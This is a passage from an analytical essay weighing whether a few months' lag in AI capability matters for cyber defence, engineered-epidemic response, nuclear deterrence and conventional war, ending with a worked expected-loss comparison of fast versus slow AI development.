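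If someone finds a flaw before a technology is in use, nobody has to patch it later. In July 2026 Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers. Experts had already reviewed HAWK for two years when the model found the attack, using 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no hospital or bank had to replace anything. If a hostile state had found the weakness first and kept it secret, HAWK might have become a standard.

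### Hospitals, city halls and the attackers they face

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. In the Windows on Theory post *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he argues that software is insecure partly because programmers are expensive and companies have more incentive to add features than to fix bugs. If AI made programming almost free, companies could do both. They might eventually be able to prove mathematically that complex, widely used programs work as intended. Hospitals and city halls that can't afford full-time security staff could use AI agents to install patches and watch their networks day and night.

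Barak accepts that attackers may adopt AI sooner than defenders, and slow organisations show little sign yet of catching up. Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* (2026) summarises a Verizon study of more than 22,000 breaches. The US government keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to use, and organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of them, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The median time to patch rose to 43 days. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) gives the earlier figure as 32 days.

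Suppose attackers need 20 days to turn a flaw into an attack. An organisation that takes 43 days to patch then needs a head start of 23 days. Early access to a model like Mythos could provide that if the software's maintainers use it to release a patch in time. A hospital that takes a year to patch needs a head start of more than 11 months, but Fist and colleagues think open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months. If an AI agent cut the hospital's patching time to two weeks, the hospital would need no head start. Adopting existing AI would therefore help that hospital more than a longer American lead would.

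Attackers seem to be getting faster. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found that the median time between the publication of a flaw and the first known attack on it fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. However, attackers used only about 200 new flaws within a month of publication, in line with his figures for 2024 and 2025, even though the number of published flaws had risen sharply. They had used 14 (1.3 per cent) of 1,061 flaws found with AI, which is close to the rate for all flaws.

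Rapid7 (2026), another security company, reports a less reassuring trend. The number of serious new flaws that attackers used rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. Faster patching cannot prevent every attack. In Garrity's data for early 2026, attackers had used 23 per cent of the exploited flaws by the day of their publication, before many organisations could have known they needed a patch.

Criminals are also starting to use AI to find unknown software flaws. In May Google reported the first attacker it had identified using a "zero-day" exploit that it believed was created with AI's help. Zero-day exploits target flaws that the software's developers don't know about. The attacker had planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google may have prevented this. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* also reports that state-backed hackers from China, North Korea and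 Russia were using AI to research vulnerabilities.

These figures don't show what would happen if many attackers had a model like Mythos, because Anthropic had not released it to the public. Fist and colleagues expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a comparable model widely only by the end of 2026. If they were right, the first half of that year was too early to measure the effect.

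A lag of a few weeks in AI models could matter against a rival state that hunts for unknown flaws, especially if the rival saved up flaws to use all at once in a crisis. To defend against criminals who use published flaws, most organisations need faster patching more than a better model, because they often take longer to patch a flaw than attackers take to exploit it.

### Engineered disease

Biological attacks are harder to carry out than cyberattacks because information isn't enough. Barak points out that attackers must also obtain materials, make the weapon and distribute it undetected. But he thinks a lack of information may be a bigger obstacle to biological attacks than to chemical or nuclear ones, so AI could help biological attackers more. He is less sure in biology than in cybersecurity whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

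How quickly AI could help someone create a new pandemic is disputed. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House with the RAND Corporation, 2025), Fearon cites a 2025 review by Nicole Wheeler, which reported that experts were divided on whether designing an effective pandemic pathogen was feasible. Fearon adds that making a biological agent is different from producing and delivering it on an industrial scale, although a highly infectious one could spread by itself. An attacker might also obtain a known pathogen instead of designing a new one. There is no reliable figure for how long an attack would take in either case.

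The defence time is easier to estimate. Scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccines in December, about 11 months later. Many people in poorer countries waited much longer for a dose. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a threat.

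A better AI model might not save much of that time. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, while testing and manufacturing took most of the year. AI might help with both, but someone would still have to recruit volunteers, build factories and deliver doses.

Even 100 days is a long time in a fast-moving epidemic. If cases doubled every week, they would multiply about 20,000-fold over that period. If air filters, masks and testing lengthened the doubling time to three weeks, cases would multiply only 27-fold. With weekly doubling, detecting the outbreak two weeks earlier would leave a quarter as many cases when the response began. These measures need money and preparation, but not the world's most capable AI.

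A few months of lag in AI models would therefore make little difference to most biological defences, though detecting an outbreak even a few weeks late could do great harm. The speed of frontier research matters more because of its effect on attackers. If open-weight models gained a dangerous biological ability eight months after a frontier model did, governments would have little time to build factories and warning networks. Like Toner, Barak sees restrictions on what models tell people about biological weapons mainly as a way to gain time for other defences.

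Fearon worries more about individuals, small groups and laboratory accidents than about states. The risk of retaliation and of infecting its own people could deter a state from releasing a disease, but among eight billion people, more than one would be willing to try. Fearon thinks the United States and China could have a common interest in limiting AI's help with biological weapons. However, an agreement would be harder to enforce than nuclear non-proliferation, because open biological research has great benefits and prohibited work is hard to detect.

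### Submarines, mobile launchers and missile shields

Falling behind in defence would do the most damage if it let a rival stop a country from retaliating with nuclear weapons. Rodriguez, introducing a podcast interview with Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists three ways AI might do this. It could find and destroy all the weapons at once, disable the networks that command them, or improve missile defence. Aschenbrenner imagines sensors finding the weapons and billions of tiny drones disabling them. LawAI, a legal research group, considers this possible but uncertain. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* allows that superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" that could overwhelm any enemy system.

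AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* treats the danger as serious but lists what an attacker would have to do at once. The attacker must stop the other country from launching its missiles when that country detects the attack. It must also track every missile submarine in real time and destroy them all within minutes, because a single surviving submarine could be enough for a devastating reply. Against China or Russia, it must also find the mobile launchers that those countries can disperse when they expect trouble.

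Suppose a first strike has to destroy 100 targets, and the outcomes are independent. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each target would destroy them all only 37 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each. In a real attack the outcomes would not be independent, because one faulty sensor network could spoil the whole attack and one breakthrough could expose many submarines at once.

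Fearon doubts that AI could ever make a leader confident of these odds. A first strike would involve thousands of steps that nobody could test together in realistic conditions, so even a superintelligence would have little basis for estimating its chance of success. He cites Edward Geist, who argues that enough decoys may make it impossible for any computer to combine the data from all the sensors. Commanders could also use a very simple countermeasure, choosing routes by tossing coins in private, because an AI without access to the result cannot predict where they will go. If missile submarines became easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put them in large lakes, where anti-submarine forces could not easily reach them.

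A leak-proof missile defence faces similar problems. The attacker can send decoys or missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver the weapons without missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently partly because it feared American missile defences. This is evidence that countries look for ways round missile defences long before those defences are perfect. Fearon thinks a cyberattack would disable command networks only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. Countries can also disconnect critical systems from outside networks and use codes printed on paper.

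Rendall and colleagues object that a threat that is hard to imagine isn't necessarily improbable. In their view, people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon answers that if superintelligence could do anything, racing to build it would not make sense either, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power. This is a good reply to people who want to race, but it doesn't make the countermeasures more certain to work.

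AI might make a first strike only somewhat more likely to succeed. In that case, Fearon expects the threatened country to strengthen its forces, which would be expensive and could start a dangerous arms race. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make governments quick to shoot in a crisis. Either problem could arise before anyone built a system that could disarm a nuclear power.

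If Fearon is right, a country can protect its deterrent without the most capable model. It needs enough submarines and launchers, good decoys, secure communications and the money to keep improving them. Falling months behind in AI should matter little, because a rival would need years to build a nationwide missile shield and the country could see much of the work. Neglecting its nuclear forces for several years would be more dangerous. The main case in which a short lag in AI would matter is a sudden discovery that exposed all the hidden forces before the country could move them. Fearon considers this very unlikely but cannot rule it out.

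### Wars that fall short of conquest

Falling behind in defence matters more in conventional war. Fearon describes a Chinese attack on Taiwan in which AI helps China find and disable American forces in the first stage. The United States could make its missiles harder to hit by using submarines, bombers and mobile launchers, but building and positioning these would take time. He also worries about a country that can remove every enemy intrusion from its own computers while disabling the other side's communications and targeting. That advantage might be brief, but it could last long enough to decide a battle.

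Fearon guesses that the technology will favour the defender on land once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground under more accurate fire. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, while drones have helped Ukraine hold back Russian advances.

A conventional army may need years to benefit from a better AI model. Fearon expects the biggest military gains to go to the country that best uses AI to improve its arms industry, which depends on factories and government as well as ideas. In another chapter of the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller of RAND assumes that major militaries will need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely. On that assumption, a country six months behind in AI models could still be ahead in usable weapons if it integrated its models sooner, except where existing weapons need only a software update.

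A defeated country also loses less if it keeps its nuclear deterrent. Fearon compares a pre-nuclear war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The United States has far more weapons and wealth than North Korea but can't safely invade it. A nuclear-armed country that fell behind in AI might lose influence or a war over disputed territory but remain independent. K would then be well below the loss from conquest, though a crisis could still end in nuclear war.

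RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops this approach into a strategy. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop counters to an opponent's rapidly changing AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race to AGI or restrict its pace. If the strategy worked, it would lower g at any speed of development, but it would not by itself make a misaligned AI easier to control.

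### Why one value for g misleads

A crippling cyberattack may be fairly likely and do limited damage, while the loss of a nuclear deterrent is unlikely but could end a country's independence. If a government adds their probabilities together and treats the total as the chance of conquest, it will exaggerate the cost of slowing down. The figures in this example are invented, and the losses count only if people keep control of AI:

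| Danger | Harm compared with conquest | Chance if development is fast | Chance if development is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crippling cyberattack | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Engineered epidemic | 50% | 5% | 4% |
| Loss of the nuclear deterrent | 100% | 0.5% | 1% |

Slowing down raises the risk of a cyberattack here because the country becomes less able to find flaws first, but it lowers the risk of an epidemic because attackers wait longer for better AI. Suppose it also cuts the chance of losing control from 15 to 5 per cent, as in the first example of the expected-loss model. If the government treats every danger as equally harmful as conquest, g rises from 25.5 to 35 per cent and the break-even ratio is about 1.2. If it weights each danger by its harm, the expected loss rises only from 5 to 6 per cent of the loss from conquest, and the ratio is about 0.15.

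The weighted result is most sensitive to the chance of losing the nuclear deterrent. If slowing down raised that chance from 1 to 10 per cent, the ratio would rise to 1.0. If it instead raised the chance of a crippling cyberattack in the last column from 30 to 60 per cent, the ratio would rise to about 0.4. Anyone who argues that slowing down is too dangerous because of China therefore needs to explain which Chinese capability they fear, how slowing down would make it more likely, and why the United States could not counter it in time.
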